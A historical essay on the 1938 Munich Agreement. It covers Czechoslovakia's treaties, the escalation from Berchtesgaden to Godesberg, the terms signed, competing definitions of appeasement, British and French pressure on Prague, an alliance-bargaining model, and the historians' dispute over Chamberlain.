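# Great powers sacrificing a smaller state to buy peace, from Munich onward

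## What was agreed at Munich, and what appeasement means

The Munich Agreement of September 1938 required Czechoslovakia to hand its German-speaking border districts to Nazi Germany. Adolf Hitler signed it for Germany, Neville Chamberlain for Britain, Édouard Daladier for France and Benito Mussolini for Italy in the early hours of 30 September. The Czechoslovak government took no part in the conference. Britain and France agreed to the transfer because they hoped to avoid a European war. Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, and politicians have since used "Munich" as shorthand for giving in to an aggressor and getting nothing in return. The agreement is also the best-known example of a narrower kind of bargain, in which great powers try to secure peace by giving away what belongs to a smaller state.

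### The Sudeten Germans and the treaties

Czechoslovakia was created in 1918, when the Austro-Hungarian Empire broke up. Its borders took in more than three million Germans, almost 23 per cent of the population, and nobody consulted them. Most lived along the mountainous rim of Bohemia and Moravia, the western part of the country, in districts that came to be called the Sudetenland. They worked in export industries, which the Depression hit hard, and by 1936 Germans made up 60 per cent of the country's unemployed. Konrad Henlein founded the Sudeten German Party in 1933, and in May 1938 it won 88 per cent of the German vote.

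The same mountains were the country's main defence. They had marked the edge of the Czech lands since the early Middle Ages and blocked the way from Germany, and Czechoslovakia had built its fortifications in them. Hitler's public claim was about the people who lived there, but a frontier redrawn by language, even one based on an honest count, would run behind the forts and strip the country of its defences.

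Two great powers had promised to fight for Czechoslovakia. The French promise dated from the Locarno Treaties of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western frontiers but would not guarantee its eastern ones. *What's the context* (2015), a British government history of the treaties, explains that France made up for this by signing mutual assistance treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia. *Locarno 1925*, by Foreign Office historians, adds that the negotiators reworded the main pact so that France could act against Germany if the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War, decided to respond to a German attack on either country.

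The Soviet promise came ten years later, in a treaty of 16 May 1935 that obliged the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia to give each other immediate help against unprovoked attack by a European state. A protocol of the same day, reprinted in German in *Dokumente zu den europäischen Paktverhandlungen und zur Wiederherstellung der deutschen Wehrfreiheit* (1935), limited that duty to cases in which France was also helping the victim. The Red Army could reach Czechoslovakia only through Poland or Romania, and both refused to let it pass.

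Britain had made no promise to defend Czechoslovakia. On 24 March 1938, less than two weeks after Germany annexed Austria, Chamberlain told the House of Commons what Britain's commitments were. The official record, Hansard's *HC Deb 24 March 1938*, shows that he named France, Belgium, Portugal, Iraq and Egypt, as well as a general provision of the League's Covenant that allowed but did not require Britain to help a victim of aggression. He then considered pledging to support France if it went to war for Czechoslovakia, or making a pledge directly to Czechoslovakia. He refused both, saying that either would take the decision for war out of the government's hands in a region where Britain's vital interests were weaker than in France and Belgium. But he warned that if war broke out, "the inexorable pressure of facts" might draw in countries with no legal duty to fight.

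This arrangement was fragile. The Soviet Union's obligation depended on France. The French government had told Britain that it would keep its word, according to an MP's question in Hansard's *HC Deb 17 March 1938*, but it did not want to face Germany alone and followed the lead of the British government, which was avoiding a commitment.

### How the demand grew, April to September 1938

Hitler met Henlein in Berlin on 28 March and told him to ask for more than the Czechoslovak government could accept. On 24 April, at Karlsbad, Henlein put forward eight points that amounted to autonomy for the Germans inside Czechoslovakia and did not require a change of frontier.

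The May scare began around 20 May, when President Edvard Beneš, fearing a German invasion, called up part of the army. On 21 May Britain made formal representations in Berlin. No invasion followed, but Hitler reacted by ordering that Operation Green, the plan to attack Czechoslovakia, go ahead by 1 October at the latest. Chamberlain later told the Commons that Berlin had taken the May protest as a public rebuff, and for that reason his government delivered its later warnings privately.

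Chamberlain's speech of 28 September, in Hansard's *HC Deb 28 September 1938*, is the fullest contemporary account of the weeks that followed. He was defending his own policy in the middle of the crisis, but he was also a direct participant. According to Chamberlain, the British mediator, Lord Runciman, spent August narrowing the gap between the two sides, while Britain pressed Beneš to concede as much as he could. On 6 September Beneš offered what became known as the Fourth Plan, which Runciman thought met almost all of the Karlsbad demands. The Sudeten leaders broke off talks almost at once over a clash at Mährisch-Ostrau. A British observer found that the importance of the clash had been much exaggerated. On 12 September Hitler, speaking at Nuremberg, publicly raised self-determination for the first time. Riots followed, with 21 dead by the official Czechoslovak count. On 14 September,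 about a week after Beneš's offer, Henlein announced that the Karlsbad points, which called for autonomy, no longer sufficed.

Chamberlain flew to Hitler's mountain home at Berchtesgaden on 15 September. They talked for three hours with only an interpreter present. Hitler demanded that the Sudeten Germans have the right to join Germany, and said he would risk a world war rather than wait. If Britain accepted the principle, he was ready to discuss how to carry it out. Chamberlain went home to consult. On 19 September Britain and France proposed that Czechoslovakia transfer every district where more than half the inhabitants were German. In exchange, Britain would join an international guarantee of the new frontiers, and this guarantee would replace Czechoslovakia's treaties with France and the Soviet Union. Czechoslovakia first asked for arbitration, but accepted the proposal on 21 September.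 A few days later, its minister in London wrote to the British Foreign Secretary that it had accepted "under extreme duress" (the letter is preserved in Papers Past, the New Zealand newspaper archive).

Chamberlain arrived at Godesberg, on the Rhine, on 22 September with everything Hitler had asked for a week before. Hitler turned it down, saying the arrangements were too slow and gave the Czechs too many chances to evade them. In a written memorandum, he demanded the majority-German districts and some additional land. All Czechoslovak soldiers and officials had to leave, and German troops had to move in, by 1 October, with voting to follow in November. A press report of 27 September, also in Papers Past, lists police, customs officials and frontier guards among those who had to go. Hitler also declined a non-aggression pact with Czechoslovakia while its Polish and Hungarian minorities remained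 unsatisfied.

The first draft was even harsher, setting the evacuation for 26 to 28 September, according to *Der Höhepunkt der Krise und die Münchener Konferenz*, which draws on the minutes of the British diplomat Ivone Kirkpatrick. Chamberlain and his adviser Horace Wilson objected that this was impossible, and Hitler agreed to change the date to 1 October. He presented this as a favour to Chamberlain, though his generals had been working towards that date since May.

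In describing Godesberg, Chamberlain admitted that Hitler told him afterwards that he had never expected Chamberlain to come back with the principle accepted. Chamberlain took this as proof that Hitler had not deceived him. The remark fits at least as well with Hitler having made a demand he expected the other side to refuse, then making a new one when they accepted it.

Prague rejected the memorandum on 25 September, having already mobilised about a million men. The next day France said it would honour its treaty if Germany attacked, and Britain said it would support France once French forces were fighting, almost the pledge Chamberlain had refused in March. Europe came closest to war after the powers had already conceded the territory, in a dispute over how and when Germany would take it. Chamberlain wrote to Hitler, "You can get all essentials without war and without delay." At Britain's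 request, Mussolini asked Hitler to wait 24 hours, and the four leaders met in Munich on 29 September.

### The terms

The agreement, reproduced in the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Munich Agreement* (1938), has eight articles and an annex. Its opening words describe agreement on the cession as "already reached in principle", and the articles deal only with carrying it out. German troops would enter four zones marked on an attached map between 1 and 7 October, and occupy the rest of the land of "preponderantly German character" by 10 October. Czechoslovakia was responsible for evacuating the land without destroying any existing installations. It had four weeks to release Sudeten Germans who wished to leave its army and police, and to free Sudeten German political prisoners. Individuals had six months to opt into or out of the transferred land.

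An international commission would settle what the map left open, including where to hold plebiscites (local votes on which country to belong to) and where to draw the final frontier. The Evening Post's *Munich Agreement* (1938) lists the commission's members as the state secretary of the German foreign ministry, the British, French and Italian ambassadors in Berlin, and one Czech. On 1 October the commission considered whether "installations" covered the fortifications. The World War II Database's *Meeting Minutes of International Commission on Sudetenland, 1 Oct 1938* (1938) records the French ambassador arguing that Hitler had meant power stations and the like, and that the forts were a separate, military matter. In the annex, Britain and France stood by their offer of a guarantee, and Germany and Italy promised to add theirs once the Polish and Hungarian claims were settled.

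Czechoslovakia lost about 29,000 square kilometres of land, some 3.5 million citizens and much of its heavy industry, and no plebiscite was held. The agreement gives no totals for land or people.

| | Anglo-French proposals, 19 September | Godesberg memorandum, 24 September | Munich Agreement, 29–30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Districts more than half German | The same, plus some additional areas | Four mapped zones, plus other land of mainly German character |
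| Who draws the line | An international body adjusts it | Germany, by map, subject to later votes | The international commission, beyond the four zones |
| Handover | Direct transfer, no date | German occupation complete by 1 October | German occupation in stages, 1 to 10 October |
| Plebiscites | Transfer preferred to a vote | In November, with German and Czech troops holding the areas until the vote | By the end of November, with international bodies holding the areas |
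| Movable goods | No provision | Food, cattle and raw materials stay | No ban on removal, but installations stay intact |
| Guarantee | Britain offers to join one | None | Britain and France; Germany and Italy later |

In Hansard's *HC Deb 03 October 1938*, Chamberlain compared the Munich terms with Hitler's Godesberg demands point by point and claimed that every difference favoured Czechoslovakia. On paper he was right, since Munich allowed ten days for the occupation instead of one and replaced a German map with a commission that had one Czech member. Two days later Winston Churchill, then a Conservative critic of the government, said in a speech published by the International Churchill Society that Hitler had demanded £1 at pistol point, then £2, and had finally consented to take £1 17s. 6d. "and the rest in promises of goodwill". There were twenty shillings to the pound, so by Churchill's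 figures Munich had recovered an eighth of what Godesberg had added.

Churchill's arithmetic exaggerates the modest growth in territory between Berchtesgaden and Godesberg. It seems about right as a measure of who would control the handover, since German troops still marched in on 1 October and the voting still came later, if at all. Chamberlain also said in the same speech that the four leaders met only to settle how the Sudetenland would be transferred, a point his critics tend to overlook. Britain and France had decided on 19 September that Germany should have it, and Prague had accepted two days later.

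### What the word means

Chamberlain used "appeasement" as a positive term. In March he had called appeasement in Europe a goal for all men of good will, and on 3 October he told the Commons that "the path which leads to appeasement is long and bristles with obstacles". He meant a continent at peace. After 1938 the word came to mean a method of seeking peace, usually one regarded as foolish.

Whether appeasement can work depends partly on how it is defined. The historian Paul Kennedy defined it as settling quarrels by admitting and satisfying grievances through rational negotiation and compromise, and he found it in British policy from 1865 to 1939. The political scientist Stephen Rock defined it as reducing tension with an adversary by "removing the causes of conflict and disagreement". Daniel Treisman, in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), quotes both and objects that they make appeasement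 too easy to defend. Rock's definition does not require the appeaser to give anything up, so it means nearly the same as conciliation, which few people oppose. Treisman instead defines appeasement as making unilateral concessions to a challenger, or a potential one, in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict.

The definitions give different results when applied to Munich, and some of them leave its failures out of appeasement. Chamberlain could have accepted Kennedy's. In his speech of 28 September he regretted that the League had never used the Covenant's article on revising treaties by agreement, and he treated the Sudeten question as a real grievance that had been neglected for too long. Berchtesgaden and the Anglo-French proposals more or less fit Kennedy's definition. Godesberg does not, because an ultimatum with German troops on the frontier is hardly rational negotiation. A defender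 of appeasement in Kennedy's sense can therefore say that the worst part of the episode was not appeasement. Rock's wording allows a similar defence. If the true cause of conflict was Hitler's wish to dominate Europe, handing over the Sudetenland did not remove it, and the policy may not have been appeasement at all.

Treisman's definition includes them. It refers only to what the conceding state gives and what it hopes for, so a concession can count as appeasement whether the aggressor's grievance is genuine or invented, and even if nobody expects the aggressor to reform. Whether appeasement turns out well or badly then depends on the facts of each case. Because the definition includes the words "or delaying", a concession that only postpones a war has partly succeeded if the conceding state uses the time better than the aggressor does. Eleven months separated Munich from the German invasion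 of Poland, and historians still disagree about which side used them better.

Whether the concession at Munich was "unilateral" depends on whether promises count as something given in return. Hitler told Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was the last of his territorial ambitions in Europe, held out the prospect of a future guarantee, and on 30 September signed a joint declaration that Britain and Germany would settle their differences by consultation. If such promises count, the concession was not unilateral, and Treisman's definition of appeasement excludes the case that gave the word its bad name. The sensible reading is that a concession is unilateral when the aggressor gives up nothing it already holds and only refrains, for the time being, from using force.

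### A bargain with three parties

None of these definitions specifies who bears the loss. Their wording suggests two states, one that makes demands and one that yields something of its own. Hitler raised such a case at Godesberg when he told Chamberlain that there was "one awkward question, the Colonies", though not one worth a war. Had Britain handed over a colony, it would have been appeasing Germany by giving up part of its own empire. The people living there would also have borne the loss, but neither man mentioned them.

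In the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938, Germany was the aggressor, the party that threatens force unless it gets what it wants. Britain and France were the conceding powers, which accepted the demand although another country would bear the loss. Czechoslovakia was the sacrificed state, the country whose land or security the others gave up. The same pattern had appeared in 1935, when the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to let Italy have two-thirds of Abyssinia, now Ethiopia. The press found out, and a public outcry forced both men to resign.

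Real cases don't fit the labels neatly. France was a conceding power but also Czechoslovakia's ally by treaty, while Britain had no such obligation. Chamberlain told the Commons on 28 September that in the Anglo-French talks ten days earlier both governments had wanted a solution that "would not automatically compel France to take action". Poland and Hungary, which were neither threatening Britain nor bargaining with it, made their own claims to Czechoslovak land as soon as they saw Germany's succeed.

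A two-sided account of appeasement misses how the decision changes when a third country bears the loss. A government that gives away its own territory feels the loss directly and has every reason to weigh it. Chamberlain and Daladier were weighing a certain loss to Czechoslovakia against a possible war for their own countries. Britain and France also faced losses, such as a weaker ally or a damaged reputation, but these would come later and were easier to doubt. Mary Heimann, in *Czechoslovakia Between the Wars*, observes that the usual story of Munich stresses the failures of Britain and France, which oddly pushes Czechoslovakia to the margins of its own crisis.

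The Munich agreement could not be carried out peacefully without Czechoslovakia's cooperation. Czechoslovak troops held the forts, the army had just mobilised, and the agreement required the Czechoslovak government to clear the territory and hand it over undamaged. Britain and France therefore had to get Prague to agree, whereas a state surrendering its own colony only has to decide to do so.

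## How Britain and France made Czechoslovakia give way

Hitler made speeches about Beneš but did not negotiate with him. Chamberlain brought Hitler's demand back from Berchtesgaden, British and French ministers agreed to it in London, and their diplomats presented it in Prague as friendly advice. Czechoslovakia had prepared for a German threat with forts, an army and a treaty with France, but it had not prepared for Britain and France to threaten to leave it to fight alone.

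### The Runciman mission

The pressure began with mediation. According to Hansard, Chamberlain told the Commons that his government had considered three options in July: threatening Germany with war, standing aside, or trying to bring the two sides together. It chose the third and sent Lord Runciman, a former cabinet minister, who reached Prague on 3 August. The mission was nominally independent, but its chief of staff, Frank Ashton-Gwatkin, was on loan from the Foreign Office.

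Runciman had leverage only over Beneš, who needed British goodwill; Henlein had orders from Hitler not to settle. Runciman repeatedly pressed Beneš for concessions and met Henlein several times without pressing him in the same way. On 3 September the British minister in Prague, Basil Newton, told Beneš to go "forthwith and unreservedly to the limit of concessions", and Runciman backed him. Newton could not tell Beneš whether anything short of Henlein's full Karlsbad programme would be enough. Carr, the American minister in Prague, reported in a telegram of 7 September (*760F.62/688*) a general feeling that the government would not have gone so far without "extraordinary pressure" from Britain. Czech officials told him that these concessions were the final limit, but on 19 September Britain and France asked Czechoslovakia to give up territory.

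Runciman gave his conclusions in a letter to Chamberlain dated 21 September, which the American radio commentator Kaltenborn (1938) reprinted with the rest of the British White Paper in *I Broadcast the Crisis*. He blamed Henlein and his deputy, Karl Hermann Frank, for the final break. He thought their more extreme followers had used the clash at Mährisch-Ostrau as an excuse to stop negotiating because Beneš's last offer was so favourable. He also found most of the Sudeten complaints justified. Czech officials who spoke little German ran German districts, the state settled Czech farmers among Germans, and people widely believed that Czech firms got the public contracts. He wrote that Czech rule had been tactless and petty, though "not actually oppressive".

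From this he concluded that Germany should have the mainly German districts at once, without a vote, because a vote would be "a sheer formality". This conclusion seems inconsistent with his findings. If one side had offered almost everything and the other had wrecked the talks, the obvious remedy was to make the second side accept the offer. The American journalist Dorothy Thompson called the letter illogical and suspected that he had written it to fit what Hitler and Chamberlain had already agreed.

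There is some evidence for her view. On 17 September Runciman had told the British Cabinet that Czechoslovakia would have to give up some land, perhaps "no more than cutting off certain fringes", meaning the areas around Cheb and Aš in the far west. Someone, probably Ashton-Gwatkin, revised the letter late to bring it into line with British policy. Ashton-Gwatkin recalled in 1970 that Runciman had asked him for a report that would "support the Prime Minister's policy".

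The letter cannot have persuaded Beneš, who gave way on the day it was dated, a week before its publication. Its audience was in Britain and France. The two governments had already cited Runciman's account of his mission when they drew up their proposals, and the letter gave them a neutral mediator's word that the demand was fair. Once a mediator has endorsed an aggressor's demand, a government that rejects it looks like the obstacle to peace rather than a country defending itself.

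Beyond the question of frontiers, Runciman also wanted Czechoslovakia to become neutral like Switzerland, to silence parties and people who agitated against its neighbours, and to promise never to take aggressive action against a neighbour to meet its obligations to other states. That last promise would have made Czechoslovakia of little use to France as an ally.

### The proposals of 19 September and the first refusal

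The eight-point Anglo-French proposals provided for a possible exchange of populations as well as the transfer and the guarantee. They also ruled out transferring smaller areas based on a higher German percentage, which the two governments said "would not meet the case". In the *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives*, a British minister conceded that the 50 per cent line was "a great deal" for Prague to accept, and said that neither France nor Czechoslovakia would have agreed without some promise of a guarantee.

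Chamberlain had to see Hitler again by Wednesday, two days later, so Prague had to answer as soon as possible. Roger Cambon, a French diplomat in London, showed the text to the American embassy before delivery. The American ambassador, Kennedy, reported to Washington in *760F.62/908* that Cambon was "sick at the result" and did not see how Beneš, who had no authority to accept such terms without his parliament, could reply at once. Cambon also believed that France's treaty with Czechoslovakia would survive, but under the text as delivered, the guarantee was to replace it.

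Prague objected on 20 September and asked for arbitration of the dispute. According to a press report, *Czech Cabinet Answers Powers*, the request rested on a treaty that Germany had signed with Czechoslovakia as part of the Locarno settlement and had reaffirmed when it reoccupied the Rhineland in 1936. One possible tribunal was a commission of one German, one Czech and three neutrals.

The Anglo-French proposals were based on what Hitler would accept. The reply was clever because arbitration would instead have started from what Germany had signed. But a tribunal would have needed weeks, and Chamberlain was due back in Germany within days.

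### The démarche of 21 September

Newton and the French minister, Victor de Lacroix, made a joint démarche, a formal diplomatic representation, at two in the morning on 21 September. The Prague correspondent of the *Daily Telegraph* obtained what a source told him were its terms, and the United Press Association's *Why the Czechs Yielded* passed them on. The wording is a journalist's, not that of the two governments. By this account the message had five parts:

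1. Britain and France wished to prevent a European war and an invasion of Czechoslovakia.
2. If Prague refused, it would bear the responsibility for the consequences.
3. It would also be guilty of destroying British-French solidarity, because Britain had no obligation to the Czechs even if France felt bound by its own.
4. If war came because Prague refused, France would not fulfil its treaty.
5. Prague must answer immediately.

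The fourth part did the most damage. The Soviet Union had to help Czechoslovakia only if France did, so by withdrawing its promise France also released the Soviet Union. Blaming Czechoslovakia in advance for the war reinforced the threat, because treaties of mutual assistance cover unprovoked attack, and a country blamed by its own ally will struggle to claim help from anyone. The accusation also gave Britain and France a justification to offer their own publics if they stood aside.

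Lacroix may have gone further in person. The Paris correspondent of the *News Chronicle* reported that Lacroix warned the Czech ministers that Poland and Hungary, as well as Hitler, would "have a free hand" unless they accepted the plan without changes. According to the correspondent, the French foreign minister, Georges Bonnet, approved the warning without consulting the Cabinet, where five ministers opposed the plan before giving in under pressure.

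Neither newspaper named its source, but the Czechoslovak government publicly confirmed the substance of their reports. In a communiqué that day, it blamed "irresistible pressure" from Britain and France, and in an official broadcast it told the country that neither was prepared to help.

Bonnet later defended himself by saying that the Czechoslovak prime minister, Milan Hodža, had asked for the warning so that the government could show it had no choice. Beneš's side disputed this. Hodža certainly needed help at home. Another telegram from Kennedy, *760F.62/973*, relayed news from the Foreign Office that Hodža was having trouble with the party leaders and could not yet give a definite acceptance. Even if Bonnet was right, the request makes sense only if Hodža already believed that France would not fight. It would mean that the Czech leaders used the ultimatum as cover, not that they wanted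 what it demanded.

The foreign minister, Kamil Krofta, conveyed the government's acceptance at five that afternoon, fifteen hours after the démarche. The government reportedly made it conditional on Britain and France still coming to its aid if Germany attacked. Demonstrations broke out, the government resigned, and a new one under General Jan Syrový stood by the acceptance.

### Mobilisation, and the closed room at Munich

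Britain and France suspended their pressure on Czechoslovakia after Hitler made new demands at Godesberg. While Chamberlain was still at Godesberg, they sent Prague a message that they "cannot continue to take the responsibility of advising them not to mobilise", according to a letter from Jan Masaryk, the Czechoslovak minister in London, in *Czechoslovakia's Attitude Confirmed*. So they had been advising Czechoslovakia not to call up its army, even with German divisions on its frontier. Prague ordered general mobilisation on the evening of 23 September and was careful to announce that it had not acted against British and French advice.

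Newton then handed over the Godesberg memorandum, explaining that Britain was acting only as an intermediary and was neither advising nor pressing Prague. Prague rejected the memorandum. According to *760F.62/1125*, on 26 September, as France renewed its promise to fight, Bonnet told Bullitt, the American ambassador in Paris, that the British had indicated they would send their fleet and air force to help at once.

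Prague accepted the Munich terms five days after rejecting the Godesberg terms. The Munich terms were somewhat milder, but Czechoslovakia was also in a stronger position because its army was now in the field. The larger change was in what Britain and France wanted, since they had left Prague free to refuse the Godesberg terms but had signed the Munich agreement. This is the closest the crisis comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that the British and French stance mattered more to Prague's answer than the details of the demand.

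In his appeal of 28 September, Chamberlain had offered to discuss the arrangements with Hitler and "representatives of the Czech Government". Hitler invited only Britain, France and Italy, and all three accepted. Two Czechoslovak diplomats, Vojtěch Mastný and Hubert Masařík, travelled to Munich and waited at a hotel under police guard. By Masařík's account, Ashton-Gwatkin, the official from the Runciman mission, told them in the evening that if they refused the terms, they would have to settle with Germany alone. After midnight Chamberlain and Daladier gave them the text of the agreement, and the delegates learned that the powers expected no answer.

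The exclusion humiliated the Czechs and also kept them from bargaining. A delegation in the room could have contested the map, offered one district to keep another, or asked what would happen to the forts. Instead, the Czechs received a finished text, and changing it would have meant reopening a deal among four great powers. Around noon on 30 September Krofta told the British, French and Italian ministers that his government submitted to an agreement made "without Czechoslovakia and against her".

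### Why a threatened state listens to its ally

*To Concede or to Resist?* (Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds, 2014) argues that an alliance can make a threatened state more willing to concede, although people usually think of alliances as making states harder to bully. The ally would have to share the burden of a war, but it often cares less about the dispute than the threatened state does. It may therefore press that state to concede, and the state will listen if it values the alliance enough.

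Their model is a game between a challenger, a target and the target's ally, but a simpler calculation shows the logic. Let *V* be the value to the target of what the challenger demands, and *c* the target's cost of war. Its chance of winning is *p* with the ally and *q*, which is lower, without. If conceding counts as zero, then:

- with the ally's help, the target prefers to fight when *pV* > *c*;
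- alone, it prefers to fight only when *qV* > *c*.

When *c* lies between *qV* and *pV*, the target will fight with the ally's help but yield without it, so the ally in effect makes the decision. The ally values the disputed good at *v* and its cost of war is *k*, so it prefers that the target concede whenever *pv* < *k*. Because *v* is smaller than *V*, the target wants to resist some demands that the ally wants it to accept.

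The target may also lose its alliance if it refuses to comply. If the alliance is worth *A*, the target complies whenever *A* is greater than *qV* − *c*. A state that values its alliance highly may therefore concede even when it would have been willing to fight alone.

Fang and colleagues also tested the argument statistically on past disputes between states and found support for it, though any single crisis may depart from the general pattern.

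France and Czechoslovakia fit the first part well. Prague needed the border districts to defend the rest of the country, while Paris saw them as a possible cause of another war with Germany. Prague resisted when it expected French help and gave way when France withdrew that help, as a state with *c* between *qV* and *pV* should.

Britain, unlike France, was not Czechoslovakia's ally, and it exerted its influence through France. Tim Bouverie's *Appeasement*, as The New York Review of Books summarises it, describes Chamberlain keeping both sides "guessing". He told Paris and Prague not to count on British help if they refused to make concessions, and told Berlin that Britain might still join a war. Britain restrained France by refusing its repeated requests for a public promise of support. The French followed the British lead and then used the same means on Czechoslovakia.

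In the theory, a target gives up the disputed good partly to keep its ally, but this motive is harder to find in the Czech case. Under the proposals of 19 September, Prague was to give up both the land and the alliance, and the land contained the forts that made Czechoslovakia worth having as an ally. That left little of the alliance's value, *A*, to protect. Prague's fear of fighting without allies and its hope of a substitute for the alliance better explain why it accepted. Masaryk wrote that his government had accepted because it understood this to be the last demand, and because it took the pressure to mean that Britain and France would take responsibility for the reduced frontiers.

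### Beneš's choice

Beneš had offered some territory before anyone publicly asked for it. In mid-September he sent a minister, Jaromír Nečas, to Paris with a secret plan to cede between 4,000 and 6,000 square kilometres, on condition that Germany also took in 1.5 to 2 million Sudeten Germans. He meant to keep the main fortifications while removing much of the German minority. Nečas was to hide that the idea came from Beneš.

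The plan would have given up between a seventh and a fifth of the land Czechoslovakia eventually lost, far less than the Munich agreement took. It was still a serious bargaining mistake. Until then, Beneš's friends could not be sure that he would give up any land. Once they knew he would, the argument was about how much, and the British and French governments settled that between themselves in London.

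The case for fighting was that the army was efficient and ready, and that all the major parties and large crowds supported resistance. There was also reason to think that France would join in once the shooting started. In early September Daladier told the American ambassador in Paris that he had warned the German embassy that France would mobilise and attack at once if German soldiers crossed the frontier, whatever Britain did (Bullitt, *760F.62/703*). On 10 September Krofta told the American minister in Prague that he had "no doubt" that Britain would support France in helping Czechoslovakia (Carr, *760F.62/725*). On this view Beneš should have refused, let Germany attack, and left Daladier to explain to the French public why he was breaking a treaty.

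France had now told Beneš it would stay out. If he refused to give way and France meant what it said, Czechoslovakia would fight Germany without France or Britain, the Soviet Union would have no duty to help, and Poland and Hungary would probably join the attack. One Czech of the time called it a choice between "murder and amputation with a chance of further survival". P. E. Caquet, whose *The Bell of Treason* is generous to the Czech army and sharply critical of Chamberlain, still thinks defeat would have been inevitable.

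The government defended its decision in the broadcast of 21 September, saying it had made the sacrifice to preserve the state's independence. "God knows it is more courageous to live than to commit suicide," the announcer said. He also complained that allies were imposing terms usually "dictated to vanquished enemies". A defeated Czechoslovakia would have lost the same land and more, along with a great many people, so the argument is strong if the remaining state could survive, but its survival depended on Britain and France, which had just threatened to abandon it.

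Radio Prague International's *The road to the Munich Agreement* (2024) repeats the common Czech judgement that without Western support the country had no choice. That seems right for 30 September, when Britain and France had signed the terms and would hardly have gone to war to help Prague reject them. It is less certain for 21 September. Five days after the French warning that decided the matter that night, France was again promising to fight. But France changed its position only because Hitler made new demands at Godesberg, and Beneš could not have counted on Hitler turning down what he had just been given.

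## The historians' dispute over why Britain and France conceded

Historians have argued since 1940 about why Britain and France would not fight for Czechoslovakia. They agree on most of what happened, but disagree mainly about whether Chamberlain, whose lead Daladier followed for most of the crisis, rejected a better policy that was available to him.

### The indictment and the first defence

The case against Chamberlain began as a campaign to remove him from office. Three journalists, Michael Foot, Peter Howard and Frank Owen, wrote *Guilty Men* under the name "Cato" in June 1940, just after the British army had escaped from Dunkirk. They accused Chamberlain, his predecessor Stanley Baldwin and their circle of misreading Hitler, making repeated concessions to him and leaving Britain short of arms. Churchill was prime minister by then, but Chamberlain and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary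 at the time of Munich, were still in the government, and the book ended with a call for the guilty men to go. Finney, in *The Romance of Decline* (2000), notes that "Cato" assumed Britain had been strong enough to act differently, an assumption later historians came to doubt.

Churchill set out the lasting version of the charge in 1948, in the first volume of his history of the war. He argued that Hitler had followed a programme, and that Britain, France and the Soviet Union could "easily" have stopped him in 1938. By waiting until 1939, he argued, Chamberlain went to war without a Soviet alliance and with Germany in control of Czechoslovakia's resources. Churchill had said much of this at the time, which is to his credit, but it also meant that he was defending his own position. Peden, in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* (2022), compares the two men's policies and notes that Churchill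 himself had supported the appeasement of Italy over Abyssinia in 1935, accepted Hitler's occupation of the Rhineland in 1936, and was still willing to consider giving Germany colonies in December 1937.

Chamberlain's friend Horace Wilson, who had carried his messages to Hitler, wrote a sixty-page memorandum on Munich for the record in 1941, while he was still the top official at the Treasury. Peden describes in *Sir Horace Wilson and Appeasement* (2010) how Wilson also helped the Chamberlain family choose a biographer. Wilson looked into one candidate's "outlook", ruled him out, and recommended the Oxford historian Keith Feiling, whom he found "most sympathetic". Feiling insisted on writing what he thought, and called Wilson's advice on foreign policy "amateur". But his 1946 book used Chamberlain's diary and letters to put Chamberlain's case, which was that he hated war and thought it impossible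 to ask Britons to die to stop a German-speaking minority from leaving Czechoslovakia.

### Taylor, the revisionists and Parker

A. J. P. Taylor upset the accepted view in 1961 with *The Origins of the Second World War*, which denied that Hitler had any programme for war. In Taylor's account, informed British opinion had lost faith in the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement, because the treaty denied self-determination to Germans in eastern Europe. Taylor argued that Chamberlain acted on that conviction and was little influenced by military weakness or fear of air attack. He called Munich "a triumph for all that was best and most enlightened in British life".

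Finney doubts that Taylor was defending anybody, though people often quote that line as praise. Taylor had opposed appeasement in the 1930s, and in the same book he attributes it to "timidity" and "blindness". The historian Richard Bosworth thinks the sentence can also be read as sarcasm. Later research has weakened Taylor's picture of Hitler. Evans points out in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* that researchers in the German archives have found documentary evidence that Hitler wanted world domination.

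The revisionists, who defended Chamberlain by pointing to the constraints he faced, became dominant in the later 1960s, as Britain was losing the last of its empire. Donald Cameron Watt predicted the new school in 1965, and wrote that this kind of defence had "the ring of truth" for people living through the contraction of British power. A 1967 law reduced the time government files stayed closed from fifty years to thirty, and researchers could soon read the papers of the Cabinet, the Treasury and the armed services. They found a government that faced Germany, Italy and Japan at once, with tight finances, no ally it trusted and a public that dreaded war.

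David Dilks made the fullest defence. He argued that Chamberlain hoped for the best and prepared for the worst, and that at Munich he got Hitler to give his word, so that when Hitler broke it Britain could go to war united. Other scholars on this side called appeasement "massively overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Such an explanation is hard to refute, because if a critic disproves one cause, the others are still enough to explain the policy.

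R. A. C. Parker's *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) accepted most of the constraints but still faulted Chamberlain. Parker cleared him of recklessly neglecting rearmament and of knowing nothing about Europe, but argued that he chose conciliation whenever circumstances left him a choice. Parker thought Britain should have built a close alliance with France, around which other countries, including the Soviet Union, could have gathered. He concluded that by refusing to do so, the government "probably stifled serious chances of preventing the Second World War". Historians call this the counter-revisionist view.

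The three positions overlapped in time more than their labels imply. Harold Nicolson, a member of parliament, published a cautious defence of the appeasers in November 1939, before *Guilty Men* appeared. Keith Robbins called Munich a "necessary purgatory" in 1968, before the files opened. Keith Middlemas, writing when the revisionists dominated, thought Chamberlain's policy in the winter after Munich was an illusion. John Charmley published a revisionist attack on Churchill in the same year as Parker's book.

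Historians still disagree. Simon Heffer told a History Reclaimed webinar that he had changed his mind about Chamberlain while going through the papers of 1938 and 1939, and now thinks Chamberlain's room for manoeuvre was "very limited". Caquet is much more hostile. Peden spreads his criticism more evenly, though he finds the evidence about Wilson broadly supports Parker.

### Why the same papers support opposite verdicts

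Officials write memoranda to justify decisions as well as to reach them. The files contain many reasons why Britain could not fight, and historians have to decide whether those reasons persuaded Chamberlain or only supported a policy he already preferred. Revisionists tended to take the reasons at face value. Their critics replied that doing so repeats the government's own account of its decisions.

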